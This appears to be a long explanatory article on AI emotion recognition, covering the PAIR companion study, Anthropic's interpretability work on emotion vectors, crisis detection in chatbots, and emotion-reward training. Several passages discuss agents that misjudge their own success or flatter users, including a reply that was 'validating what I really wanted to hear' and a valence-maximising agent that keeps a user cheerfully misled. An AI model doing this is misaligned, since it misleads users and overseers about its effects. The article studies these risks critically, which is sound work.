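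Readers' judgements of the emotions in a piece of writing also differ greatly from the writer's own. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who ticked the emotions each of their own posts expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the strangers matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

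| Who labelled the posts | Share of the author's emotions they found | Share of their labels that the author had also ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers unlike the author | 24% | 36% |
| Strangers like the author | 29% | 38% |
| Language models | 50% | 38% |

These are averages over the emotions, after a majority vote within each group. The models found far more of the emotions the authors had ticked, but most of the models' labels still didn't match the authors'. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race helped only slightly. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may well do better. The authors' labels are imperfect too. Some authors labeled posts they had written months earlier, and the authors ticked what a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing it.

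Many standard datasets for training software to read emotion in text use only strangers' labels, so a model can score well on them by learning which emotions strangers see in posts.

### Bodies, faces and voices

Body sensors don't solve the ground-truth problem. A wristband can measure heart rate or sweat without human judgement, but someone still has to interpret the numbers. Barrett and colleagues report that statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments found no reliable link between a category of emotion and a particular set of bodily changes. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance (a measure of sweating) can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other emotional episodes. Individual studies often find a distinctive pattern, but the pattern differs from one study to the next. The email sender's wristband might detect a racing heart but not whether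 guilt, fear or climbing stairs had caused it.

The argument over faces has gone on much longer. Many companies have sold software on the assumption that people scowl when angry and smile when happy reliably enough for a camera to infer the emotion. Barrett and colleagues tested that assumption for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They drew on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which found that people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression and the measured emotion had an average correlation of 0.31, so faces do carry some information about emotion.

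A detector also has to avoid seeing anger where there is none, and most of the studies didn't report how often people made the face without the emotion. The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 22% of those moments, and also scowls in 5% of all other moments because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. The chance that a given scowl means anger is

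$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.22}{0.05 \times 0.22 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.19$$

so a camera that spotted every scowl perfectly and called it anger would be wrong about four times in five. Apart from the 22%, these figures are invented, but any emotion that is rare and has a common facial expression will give a similar result.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that testing six emotions against six standard faces doesn't show what faces can reveal in general. People distinguish dozens of emotions, including embarrassment, triumph and sympathy, and express them in blends that involve the voice and posture as well as the face. On this view, the older research found weak links between emotions and faces because it covered too narrow a range of emotions and expressions.

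That is a reasonable objection, and Cowen and Keltner have since gathered far more data than earlier researchers had, though much of it doesn't measure what the person felt. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) used machine learning to link expressions to occasions such as weddings and sporting competitions. According to Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley, people from different cultures shared about 70% of the expressions they used in such situations. But the occasion doesn't establish what someone feels, since a guest can smile at a wedding and still be unhappy. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 21 of 28 kinds of expression had very similar meanings across cultures, but this finding concerns how observers interpret a face.

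The 2024 video experiment comes closer, because it compared 45,231 webcam recordings of faces with reported feelings. When a statistical model used one viewer's face to predict how people in the same country felt about a video, the correlation was 0.26 for the United States and 0.14 for Japan. When the model used the average of many viewers' faces, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for the limited number of viewers. Participants were told to use their faces expressively, which probably raised the correlations. Cowen and colleagues also compared each prediction with other viewers' reports, so the 0.26 doesn't measure how well a person's face reveals that person's own feelings. Cowen has a commercial interest in the results as a founder of Hume AI, but they are not very favorable to its product.

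There is also a dispute about how many emotions Cowen and Keltner have found. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* explains that researchers in an earlier study using the same videos began with 34 categories, searched the web for matching clips, and asked viewers to choose among the same 34. Barrett has objected that the statistical method in that study favours categories chosen in advance. Her own later work used photographs of professional actors. In Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, she says that the same arrangement of the face can express anger, happiness or something else, depending on the context.

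Cowen and Keltner's position is stronger for a film studio that wants to know which of two endings is sadder, because the studio can average over an audience. A chatbot has only one user to read, and although it can collect many readings, averaging them won't remove that user's own habits, such as smiling when embarrassed. The evidence supports Barrett's caution about judging how one person feels at a particular moment.

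Voices probably help most in estimating how strongly a person feels, but vocal cues don't correspond neatly to particular emotions either. Keltner himself, in a 2017 paper with Daniel Cordaro quoted by Barrett and colleagues, denied any "one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements or vocal cues and emotional experience.

### What a current language model can infer from text

A test that asks people how they feel at the time avoids some of these problems. Quan, Ding and colleagues ran such a test in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), using PAIR, a companion app that talks people through everyday events. Nineteen adults aged 18 to 33 used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. In each session they described something that had happened, then rated their valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 9. Meanwhile, the app made its own estimates from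 the description but kept them hidden so they couldn't influence the ratings.

The estimates came from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May 2026. Quan and colleagues gave it a set of instructions, which they call a scaffold, to reason in stages before choosing numbers. It had to consider what the event meant to the person, which of their goals it involved, whether it had upset their expectations and how well they could cope. For valence, the researchers also tried the model without the scaffold, and a word list that assigns each English word a fixed emotional score.

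| First estimate in each session | Correlation with self-report | Mean absolute error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.669 | 1.196 |
| Dominance | 0.538 | 1.299 |
| Arousal | 0.236 | 1.651 |
| Valence, same model without the scaffold | 0.640 | 1.334 |
| Valence, word list | 0.318 | 1.679 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimate and the rating. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the estimates account for, which is 45% for valence, 29% for dominance and about 6% for arousal. The model was fairly good at estimating how bad or good an event was, and close to useless at estimating how calm or agitated the person was. The valence correlation may slightly overstate how useful the model would be to an agent, because it pools all 19 people. Some of it could come from telling cheerful participants from gloomy ones, whereas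 an agent mostly needs to follow one person's ups and downs.

The methods appear to differ less in average error than in correlation. Even a poor method can keep its average error low by giving scores near the middle of the scale, and fitting the word list's scores to the participants' ratings, as the researchers did, encourages this. For a chatbot, this matters most at the ends of the scale, where scores that stay near the middle miss the most distressed users.

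Most of the improvement over the word list came from the language model, and the scaffold added a little. But in a preliminary test on 30 real events, three of the researchers preferred the scaffold's outputs to the plain prompt's in 84% of direct comparisons. They were judging how plausible the reasoning and predictions seemed, rather than how close the numbers were. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can become much more convincing while the estimate behind it improves only slightly.

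The model was worst at estimating intensity. Eight participants described cases where it identified the right general emotion but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." PAIR accepted both speech and typing, but it transcribed speech and discarded the tone, so the experiment doesn't show how much tone of voice would have helped the model estimate arousal.

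Participants nonetheless felt well understood. They rated the app's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, and 96% of the ratings were 5 or higher. These ratings had almost no relation to the size of the error, with correlations of −0.014 for valence, 0.029 for arousal and 0.101 for dominance. However, participants never saw the app's estimates, and a weak relation would be hard to detect when nearly all the ratings were high. Participants said they felt understood when the app asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. A developer who asks users whether a chatbot understands them is therefore measuring how well it converses, and could miss that its emotion detector is inaccurate.

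Some users also learned to manage the estimate. One softened her wording because the app kept exaggerating her feelings, while another began stating her emotions outright because it had been reading her as flat. This is sensible and gives users some control, but it also makes their messages harder to interpret. A softer message may mean that the user is calmer, or only that she has learned to write for the app. Visitors to the Amsterdam museum similarly exaggerated their expressions for the camera.

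### An agent that grades itself

PAIR made a new estimate after each conversation, and participants rated themselves again. This makes it possible to work out what the agent would have concluded about its own success if nobody had asked them. Participants' self-reported valence rose by 0.525 points per session on average. The signed error, meaning the estimate minus the self-report, was +0.213 before the conversation and −0.128 after it. The model started out slightly too optimistic and ended slightly too pessimistic, so the rise in its own estimates was

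$$0.525 + (-0.128 - 0.213) = 0.184$$

or about a third of the rise that people reported. The 0.525 covers all 1,093 sessions. Quan and colleagues don't state how many pairs of ratings lie behind the signed errors, so "about 0.18" is as precise as the result should be.

The same calculation for the other two scales is more worrying.

| Scale | Average change people reported | Signed error before | Signed error after | Change by the agent's own estimates |
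|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | +0.525 | +0.213 | −0.128 | about +0.18 |
| Dominance | +0.469 | −0.061 | −0.393 | about +0.14 |
| Arousal | +0.334 | −0.129 | −1.097 | about −0.63 |

The agent estimated that people's arousal had fallen, but on average they reported feeling more activated than before. Perhaps the model treated supportive conversation as calming, despite its instructions not to presume improvement.

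The problem was that the error changed during the conversation. A constant error would have cancelled when the agent subtracted the first estimate from the second. Averaging over more sessions wouldn't fix this, because it removes random error but leaves any consistent shift in place. On valence, the shift made the agent look worse than people's own reports did. Another model, or the same model with a different prompt, could produce a shift in the other direction, making the agent appear to have caused improvements that nobody felt.

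The reported rise isn't certain either. People rated themselves straight after a friendly conversation about their feelings, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have influenced how people described the experience. If it did, the true rise was less than 0.525, and the agent's estimate of 0.18 could be closer to the true figure than it looks. Further estimates from the same model couldn't determine how large the true rise was.

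### Emotion inside the model

Researchers have also begun to look for emotion estimates inside language models. At Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word it processes. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that go with particular emotions.

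They began with 171 emotion words. For "guilty", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a guilty character, averaged the activations over the stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. The result was a *vector*, a direction in the space of activations, and they could measure how strongly any new text pointed along it. The vectors responded to feelings that a message implied but didn't name. One test message, meant to suggest guilt, came from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday and gone to a party.

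The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the scales that psychologists use. The main direction along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and another correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. This shows that the model has learned how emotion words relate to each other, as Sofroniew and colleagues expected from its training on so much human writing. The correlations don't show that the model can place a particular user on either scale, and PAIR's arousal results, from a later Claude model, suggest that this is a separate skill.

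The vectors also don't simply record the user's feelings. In one test, a user writes that they feel really great because some Tylenol has cured their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing, even though the user still felt great. The vector was responding to the danger, which is far more useful than tracking the user's mood, but a developer who used it to measure the user's fear would be wrong.

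The researchers also checked whether the model keeps the user's emotion separate from that of the Assistant, the character it plays in a conversation. They wrote user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as an angry complaint about an unhelpful answer. Activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those just before the reply, and the latter better predicted the reply's emotional tone. So the model does not merely carry the user's emotion into its answer.

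In a further experiment, the researchers used dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for those of the other party. The same vectors worked when the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore distinguishes the two sides of a conversation but doesn't represent the user in a special way. The vectors for the other party also seem to partly encode how the speaker might react, which would distort any estimate of the user's emotion based on them.

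These patterns mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting record of anyone's mood. One detector they trained to find such a record did well on scripted dialogues, even when a character hid the emotion, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The model can still look back at earlier messages, so it may recover a user's mood when needed without storing it. The researchers stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

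The bigger limitation for building an emotion detector is that the labels came from stories and dialogues that a model wrote. The experiments show what the network represents as guilt or fear, but don't compare it with what real users reported. It is an open question whether a detector built from these activations would do better than PAIR's 0.669.

### Calibrating, hedging and asking

A developer can adjust the estimate to each person by replacing the raw estimate $\hat{v}$ with $a + b\hat{v}$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to that person's past ratings. Suppose the email sender writes dramatically, and has reported a 4 when the detector output 2 and a 5 when it output 4. Then $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$, and a raw estimate of 3 becomes 4.5. In practice the agent would need many more than two ratings. The video experiment gives some reason to expect this adjustment to help. When Cowen and colleagues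 adjusted for how intensely people in each country tend to express themselves, models trained in the United States or Japan worked much better in the other country.

PAIR used a looser kind of calibration. The model received one event that the user had rated at the start, plus a nightly summary of up to 150 words that included the model's past errors. The average valence error fell from 1.27 points in the first week to 1.15 in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants were also writing shorter messages by then, which may have made the task harder. Nine participants described corrections that the app failed to keep, or said they had eventually stopped correcting it. Even successful calibration fits the estimate only to what people report, so if the sender always plays things down, a well-calibrated agent will learn to play them down too.

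An agent can also report a range instead of a single number. With an average error of 1.2 points, an estimate of 4 is weak evidence that someone feels worse than a person estimated at 5. The range is useful when it changes what the agent does. If the sender's valence is probably between 2 and 4, the chatbot should be gentle and honest anywhere in that range, so it doesn't need to narrow it. If the message could be a joke or a sign of real despair, the right replies are very different, so the chatbot should find out which it is. An agent that works from text alone could reasonably decline to give a figure for arousal.

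To find out how someone feels, a chatbot usually has to ask. Quan and colleagues suggest that it briefly confirm its interpretation before using it to shape the advice. The wording and order matter, because "you sound really guilty" invites the person to agree, whereas "how are you feeling about it?" lets them answer first. The chatbot can then show its own reading for them to correct, as Picard wanted. But questions take effort to answer, and people who want to talk about a colleague may not want to fill in a form about themselves. PAIR's users rated three scales before and after each conversation, about four times a day for two weeks, and received up to $80 in gift cards. Few people would do that when they only wanted to ask a chatbot about an email.

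## Using the estimate to choose what to do

Even a rough estimate can help an agent choose a reply, and the agent doesn't have to be trained to raise that estimate. PAIR, the companion app from the two-week experiment, works this way. Quan and colleagues laid out the steps from a user's story to a piece of advice, and commercial language models carry them out. What users report afterwards goes into notes that the models read later but doesn't change the models themselves.

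### From a story to a suggestion

Suppose the email sender tells PAIR what happened. A small language model, the router, classifies the story as having a single trigger or several interacting ones. One unfair email is a single trigger, so the router picks short instructions for reasoning about what the event meant to the sender. If the sender had also slept badly all week and quarrelled with their sister that morning, the router would pick longer instructions that also cover the body and past experiences. In the preliminary test on 30 real events, most raters preferred the shorter instructions for 14 of the 17 single-trigger events and the longer ones for 12 of the other 13. When the model used the longer instructions on a single-trigger event, it tended to invent connections to the person's past.

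A larger model then estimates valence, arousal and dominance, along with how intense the emotion is, how controllable the situation is and what stage the event has reached. These estimates determine which of four families of *emotion regulation* PAIR uses. Emotion regulation is what people do, alone or with help, to change which emotions they have and how strongly they feel them. The families come from a model by the psychologist James Gross. PAIR leaves out the model's fifth family, which is choosing in advance which situations to enter.

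| Family | Example from PAIR's users | What it might mean for the email sender | Average rise in valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the situation | Start with the easiest part of a stalled task | Apologise to the colleague | 0.672 |
| Shift attention | Get a snack or take a break | Watch a film | 0.369 |
| Reinterpret | Remember how much you have already done today | Decide that one unfair email doesn't make you a bad colleague | 0.585 |
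| Change the response | Drink warm water and breathe deeply before an exam | Breathe slowly until the panic passes | 0.453 |

Intensity and controllability matter most in the choice. The sender can still apologise, which presumably favours changing the situation. If the colleague had left the company and couldn't be reached, reinterpreting the situation might be the best option left. Intensity was also the estimate PAIR's users most often said was wrong, so the app based its advice partly on one of its weaker estimates.

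PAIR turns the chosen strategy into a hidden plan with a reason and a next step, then talks with the user for about ten turns. It explores what happened, comforts the user and suggests an action. It can skip a stage, but only 16% of exploring turns led straight to a suggestion, compared with 72% of comforting turns.

PAIR's nightly summary also covers the user's recurring concerns and how earlier strategies turned out. One participant told PAIR about going to a café after work instead of straight home, and the app later remembered this and praised the change. But 12 of the 19 participants said it had forgotten something, and one said it kept treating a three-day-old event as current even after a correction. Quan and colleagues recommend letting users see and edit these memories, each shown with its date and source.

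### What happened to PAIR's users

Quan and colleagues sorted the sessions by whether self-reported valence and arousal started high or low. People who began a session feeling bad generally felt better afterward, while the valence of those who began feeling good changed little.

| State at the start | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious (unpleasant, activated) | +1.875 | −0.547 |
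| Dejected (unpleasant, not activated) | +1.208 | +0.780 |
| Excited (pleasant, activated) | +0.162 | +0.069 |
| Calm (pleasant, not activated) | +0.304 | +0.906 |

A good companion could produce this pattern by soothing anxious people and livening up dejected ones. Much of it could also come from *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme readings to be followed by more ordinary ones. Someone who reports a 2 is probably having an unusually bad moment, or has picked a lower number than they would on another try, so their next rating will tend to be higher. High ratings tend to fall for the same reason, and valence did fall slightly, by 0.108, in sessions that began at 7 or above. Most sessions lasted only a few minutes, which leaves little time for a mood to lift by itself, but random variation in how people use a scale can change their ratings even over that short a time.

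PAIR's experiment had no comparison group, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Quan and colleagues suggest comparing the app with journaling, where people describe an event and get no guidance. The two-week experiment also can't show whether the lifts within sessions added up to sustained positive affect.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did compare two groups, although both used a chatbot. Thirty adults talked to one that drew on data from a smart ring, and thirty talked to one that remembered only past conversations. At the start of the four weeks, valence rose within a session by about 0.5 points for people with the ring and 0.8 for those without it. The difference was not significant, and the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. PAIR's average rise was 0.525, so a chatbot can apparently do about as well without PAIR's four-way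 choice of strategy. In both experiments, people described a recent event before giving their first rating. Recalling something stressful may have lowered that rating, and some of the later rise may only mean that they had stopped thinking about it.

Quan and colleagues found no detectable difference between the four strategy families in valence or in how helpful people found the advice. This result would be expected if the choice of strategy made no difference, but it could also occur if PAIR matched strategies to situations perfectly. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by overriding PAIR's choice at random in some sessions.

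Participants also gave their second rating before they had much chance to act. The email sender would rate their mood after agreeing to apologise, but before apologising. Agreeing to watch a film might raise their valence just as much, although the film would not help the colleague.

Users gave 44 answers to evening questions about the app's earlier advice. Of these, 24 described trying the advice with a good result, such as relief from a headache after a break from screens. Five described following it partly, doing something else or getting mixed results. Four people had already intended to do what the app suggested, eight hadn't tried the advice and three couldn't remember it. The results are encouraging for suggestions that mostly took little effort, though people may credit the advice when a headache would have gone away anyway.

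One participant said the app was "validating what I really wanted to hear" and later questioned the behaviour it had affirmed. The validation would have looked like a success if judged by a valence rating at the end of that conversation.

### Comfort, advice or a question

Users could correct the app when they felt misunderstood, and 37 of their corrections identified a fault in the app. Fifteen were about the user's emotion, and the other 22 were about the facts, the app's memory or the kind of support it offered. One participant sometimes only wanted to be heard, and felt overwhelmed when the app offered solutions. Another sometimes wanted the app to "push me a little". Users can have either wish at the same valence, so the app couldn't determine which one a user has even with a perfect emotion detector.

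Decision theory suggests that an agent could handle this by giving each possibility a probability and choosing the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the email sender writes only "I feel terrible about this", and wants either comfort or advice. Comfort here means acknowledging how bad they feel, without telling them they did nothing wrong. The values below are invented, and asking which they want scores 8 because the question is a small nuisance.

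| Action | Value if the sender wants comfort | Value if the sender wants advice |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 10 | 2 |
| Advise | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then do what they want | 8 | 8 |

If $p$ is the probability that the sender wants advice, the expected values are

$$\text{comfort}: 10 - 8p \qquad \text{advise}: 10p \qquad \text{ask}: 8$$

At $p = 0.5$, comforting is worth 6, advising 5 and asking 8, so the agent should ask. Asking is best for any $p$ between 0.25 and 0.8. Suppose the sender adds "I just can't believe I wrote that", and that people who want comfort are twice as likely to write this as people who want advice. By Bayes' rule, $p$ falls from 0.5 to a third, and the agent should still ask. Another similar message would bring $p$ down to 0.2, so the agent should then comfort them without asking.

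The question must also take little effort to answer. If the sender is typing on a phone outside the colleague's office, asking might be worth only 5, and then either comforting or advising is better than asking at every value of $p$. Much as this calculation suggests, Quan and colleagues recommend offering a quick choice between talking and practical help when the user's wish is unclear, and checking that the user is ready before giving advice.

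In *Affect Control Processes*, Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013) developed BayesAct, an agent that plans under this kind of uncertainty. BayesAct can't directly observe the user's feelings or identity, meaning the kind of person someone is in a situation, such as a student or a patient. It keeps a probability distribution over both and updates it after each observation. It then chooses actions by their expected discounted reward over the steps ahead, so it can ask a question now because the answer could help it reply better later. This setup is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*.

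BayesAct differs from most emotion-guided agents in what it counts as a good emotional result. It uses affect control theory, a sociological theory that people try to keep events consistent with shared feelings about who everyone is. Researchers measure those feelings by asking people to rate words from −4.3 to 4.3 for evaluation, potency and activity, which roughly correspond to valence, dominance and arousal. English speakers on average rate "professor" at (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) and "student" at (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), so they see a professor as about as nice as a student, but more powerful and less active.

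An event can create a different impression for a while. The distance between the lasting feelings $f_i$ and the temporary impressions $\tau_i$ is the *deflection*:

$$D = \sum_i w_i (f_i - \tau_i)^2$$

The weights $w_i$ are usually 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a professor yells at a student and now comes across as (−0.3, 1.4, 1.9). The professor's part of the deflection is $2.0^2 + 0.4^2 + 1.4^2 = 6.12$. If the professor gives the student advice instead and comes across as (1.6, 1.7, 0.4), the professor's part is only 0.03. The full calculation also includes the student and the behaviour. According to the theory, people dislike deflection and act to reduce it, and BayesAct uses this tendency to predict what they will do next.

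An agent that tries to keep deflection low aims to fit social expectations rather than make people feel as good as possible. At a funeral, for example, a joke might be the most pleasant remark available but still fit the occasion badly. BayesAct also gives weight to progress on the task, so its designers can balance that against emotional fit. Hoey and colleagues applied it to a tutor for exam practice and to a system that helps people with Alzheimer's disease wash their hands.

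Acting as a user expects can also be bad for them. If a user sees themselves as a failure, treating them as one causes little deflection, while praising them causes a lot. An agent that only minimized deflection would therefore confirm the user's low opinion of themselves. Rewards for other goals could outweigh this, but only if designers noticed the problem and set those rewards high enough.

### When the estimate suggests danger

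Makers of general chatbots mostly describe systems that act on distress. When these systems detect a possible crisis, they change the reply, switch to another model or offer outside help.

Anthropic said in December 2025 that training and written instructions shape how its chatbot Claude replies. A small separate model, called a classifier, also scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction, and can show a banner with helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. If a user dismisses the banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours.

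A separate detector can still work after a long conversation has caused the chatbot to respond badly. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Longer conversations require the model to follow how the user's meaning changes and give it more chances to go wrong.

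OpenAI has also switched models. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) described a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's tests had found that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Users who didn't ask might notice only that the chatbot's manner had changed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* lists rerouting alongside retraining and wider access to crisis hotlines, and reports a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of what the company wanted.

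A detector that reads one message at a time will miss danger that builds slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. In tests that spanned several conversations, they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

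Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. When an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason for the alert but no transcript.

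The extra review makes sense because a needless alert does more harm than a needless banner. Suppose the good of showing the banner to someone in danger is 99 times the harm of showing it to someone who isn't. The company should show it whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If the ratio for alerting the user's brother is only 9, the threshold rises to 10%. These ratios are invented, but any company that sets a threshold implicitly chooses one.

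Help also has to be in place before the crisis. The user must choose a contact, who then has a week to accept. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may struggle with the setup.

These triggers would do little to help the email sender, who is miserable but safe. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, leaving less known about other situations. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude on topics that teenagers raise. Claude offered crisis resources when users signalled self-harm, but it often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer the person to someone else.

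### Noticing without being asked

A wearable device could let an agent speak first, which is useful because people under stress may not think to ask for help. But a false alarm interrupts the person. Shimgekar and colleagues cite an earlier project in which only a fraction of the stress events that a wearable flagged warranted a response. They also cite a four-week workplace study in which people completed more exercises when sensor data set the timing than when a schedule did, but their stress did not drop significantly more.

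In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), experts tried EmBot, a prototype that starts a chat when a wearable detects stress. Several wanted EmBot to explain why it had started the chat, for instance by mentioning that the user's heart rate had gone up. The user could then reply that they had just run for a bus. Experts also wanted the system to take account of location, activity and sleep.

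Some systems are less proactive than their publicity implies. The headline of *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) presents UbiMyTherapist, a prototype from Ottawa, as detecting distress before the user asks for help. But according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, live interventions triggered by a smartwatch are still only planned. *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* reports a pilot in which 24 people compared the full prototype with three simpler setups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The added user context and emotional history made the conversation seem more empathetic and personal, but this doesn't show that the system can interrupt someone at the right moment.

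The ring chatbot talks with the person only in scheduled sessions, but it tracks their body measurements between sessions. Each day it compares about 160 measurements with the person's average over all earlier days, and a language model turns the changes into a cautious description. When one participant blamed themselves for a few unproductive days, the chatbot connected their fragile mood to signs of stress and poor recovery. The participant replied that they had used their energy travelling with their partner. In such cases, the chatbot's instructions give the person's own account priority over the data.

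A personal average makes sense because people differ so much, but it can hide a slow decline. Suppose someone sleeps seven hours a night for two weeks and then five hours a night for two more. The first short night is 29% below their average. By the end of the fourth week the average has fallen to six hours, so another five-hour night is only 17% below it. Similarly, an agent that compared today's valence with the person's usual valence would start to treat misery as normal after a bad enough month. Keeping a fixed early baseline alongside the moving average would help.

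Other systems carry the agent's emotional state across sessions, rather than the user's. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auri, a companion on a messaging app. Auri's tone changes with its simulated energy, valence and arousal, which fall after a tiring imaginary activity and recover after a night's rest. Auri also remembers what users have told it, and a separate monitor adds safety instructions when it detects extreme emotion, danger or over-dependence.

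In one part of their 21-day experiment, 15 people used Auri without its emotional expression for a week and then with it. Their average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.93 on a scale where 3 means no change in mood after talking to Auri and 5 means much better. But the average rose almost as much, from 3.17 to 3.83, for the 12 people who had the full version in both weeks, so growing used to Auri, rather than its simulated emotions, could explain most of the improvement. In another part, people gave the full version 3.67 and a plain chatbot 3.24, but they had used the full version for five days and the plain one for only two.

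### When a bad feeling fits

PAIR, the ring chatbot and Auri all leave open how a person should feel after talking to them. Guilt after sending an unfair email and grief after a death seem to fit what has happened, and many people would find it odd, or even sad, to feel neither. The usual assumption that higher valence is better may therefore not always hold.

An agent could aim for the feeling that fits the situation instead of the most pleasant one. Let $v^*$ be the valence of that feeling, and suppose that for the email sender it is 3 today and 6 once they have made up with the colleague. In the earlier invented readings, the reassuring reply left the sender at 7 and the honest one at 4. An agent that maximises valence would choose the reassurance, while one that minimises $(v - v^*)^2$ would choose the honest reply, which scores 1 against the reassurance's 16. The second agent would also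 reject the plan to keep the sender cheerfully misled, provided that $v^*$ depends on the facts and not on what the sender believes. Setting $v^*$ that way requires information about how the colleague is really doing, and the agent has only the sender's account.

Somebody also has to choose $v^*$. Affect control theory would take it from shared expectations, but those include the expectations that men don't cry and that a widow should stop grieving within a few months. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have also argued that whether an emotion fits its object is a separate question from whether it is good to feel it. For example, grief may fit a loss for years, but the mourner may still want enough relief from it to sleep tonight.

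The formula is also absurd if taken literally. If a mourner laughs at a film two days after the funeral, their valence is above $v^*$, and the agent would have a reason to make them sadder. Fit works better as a limit on methods than as a target. An agent could help someone bear a feeling that fits the facts, or act on it, without trying to persuade them that the feeling is a mistake. One of PAIR's participants valued its recognition that "saying goodbye can still make you feel sad" within a mostly happy experience. Another decided after a conversation that she didn't need to be "this upset", which can be right when a feeling fits the facts but is stronger than they warrant. Under this limit, a chatbot could help the email sender breathe slowly, get some sleep and write the apology, but it couldn't argue that there was nothing to apologise for.

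## Training an agent with emotion as the reward

PAIR doesn't change its language models based on how users feel, but a developer can train a model so that replies that cheered someone up become more likely in later conversations. This takes a very large number of conversations, including many bad ones, and few upset people would volunteer for that. Developers therefore mostly train on *simulated users*, which are language models that play a person and estimate how each reply makes that person feel.

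*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Chinese technology company Tencent for training a small language model with an *emotion reward*, a training signal that rises when the user's measured emotion improves. The name stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards".

### How a simulated user keeps score

The simulator comes from SAGE, a test of chatbots' social skills that Zhang, Ma and colleagues built at the same company and described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and an intention it must not reveal. A language model writes the background in advance, including notes on which kinds of reply would please or annoy the character.

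After each reply, the simulator works through a fixed set of questions: what the reply was trying to express, whether it fits the character's goal and hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how they feel about the reply. It then outputs a change between −10 and +10, adds this to a running score from 0 to 100, and writes the character's next message to match the new score. At 100 the character says thanks and goodbye, and at a very low score they walk out.

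Suppose the simulator plays the email sender, who secretly wants help reflecting on what happened. The score starts at 40 (the numbers here are invented).

| The agent's reply | The simulator's reasoning | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges how awful it is to reread an email you can't unsend | The agent noticed the guilt but hasn't touched on what happened | +6 | 46 |
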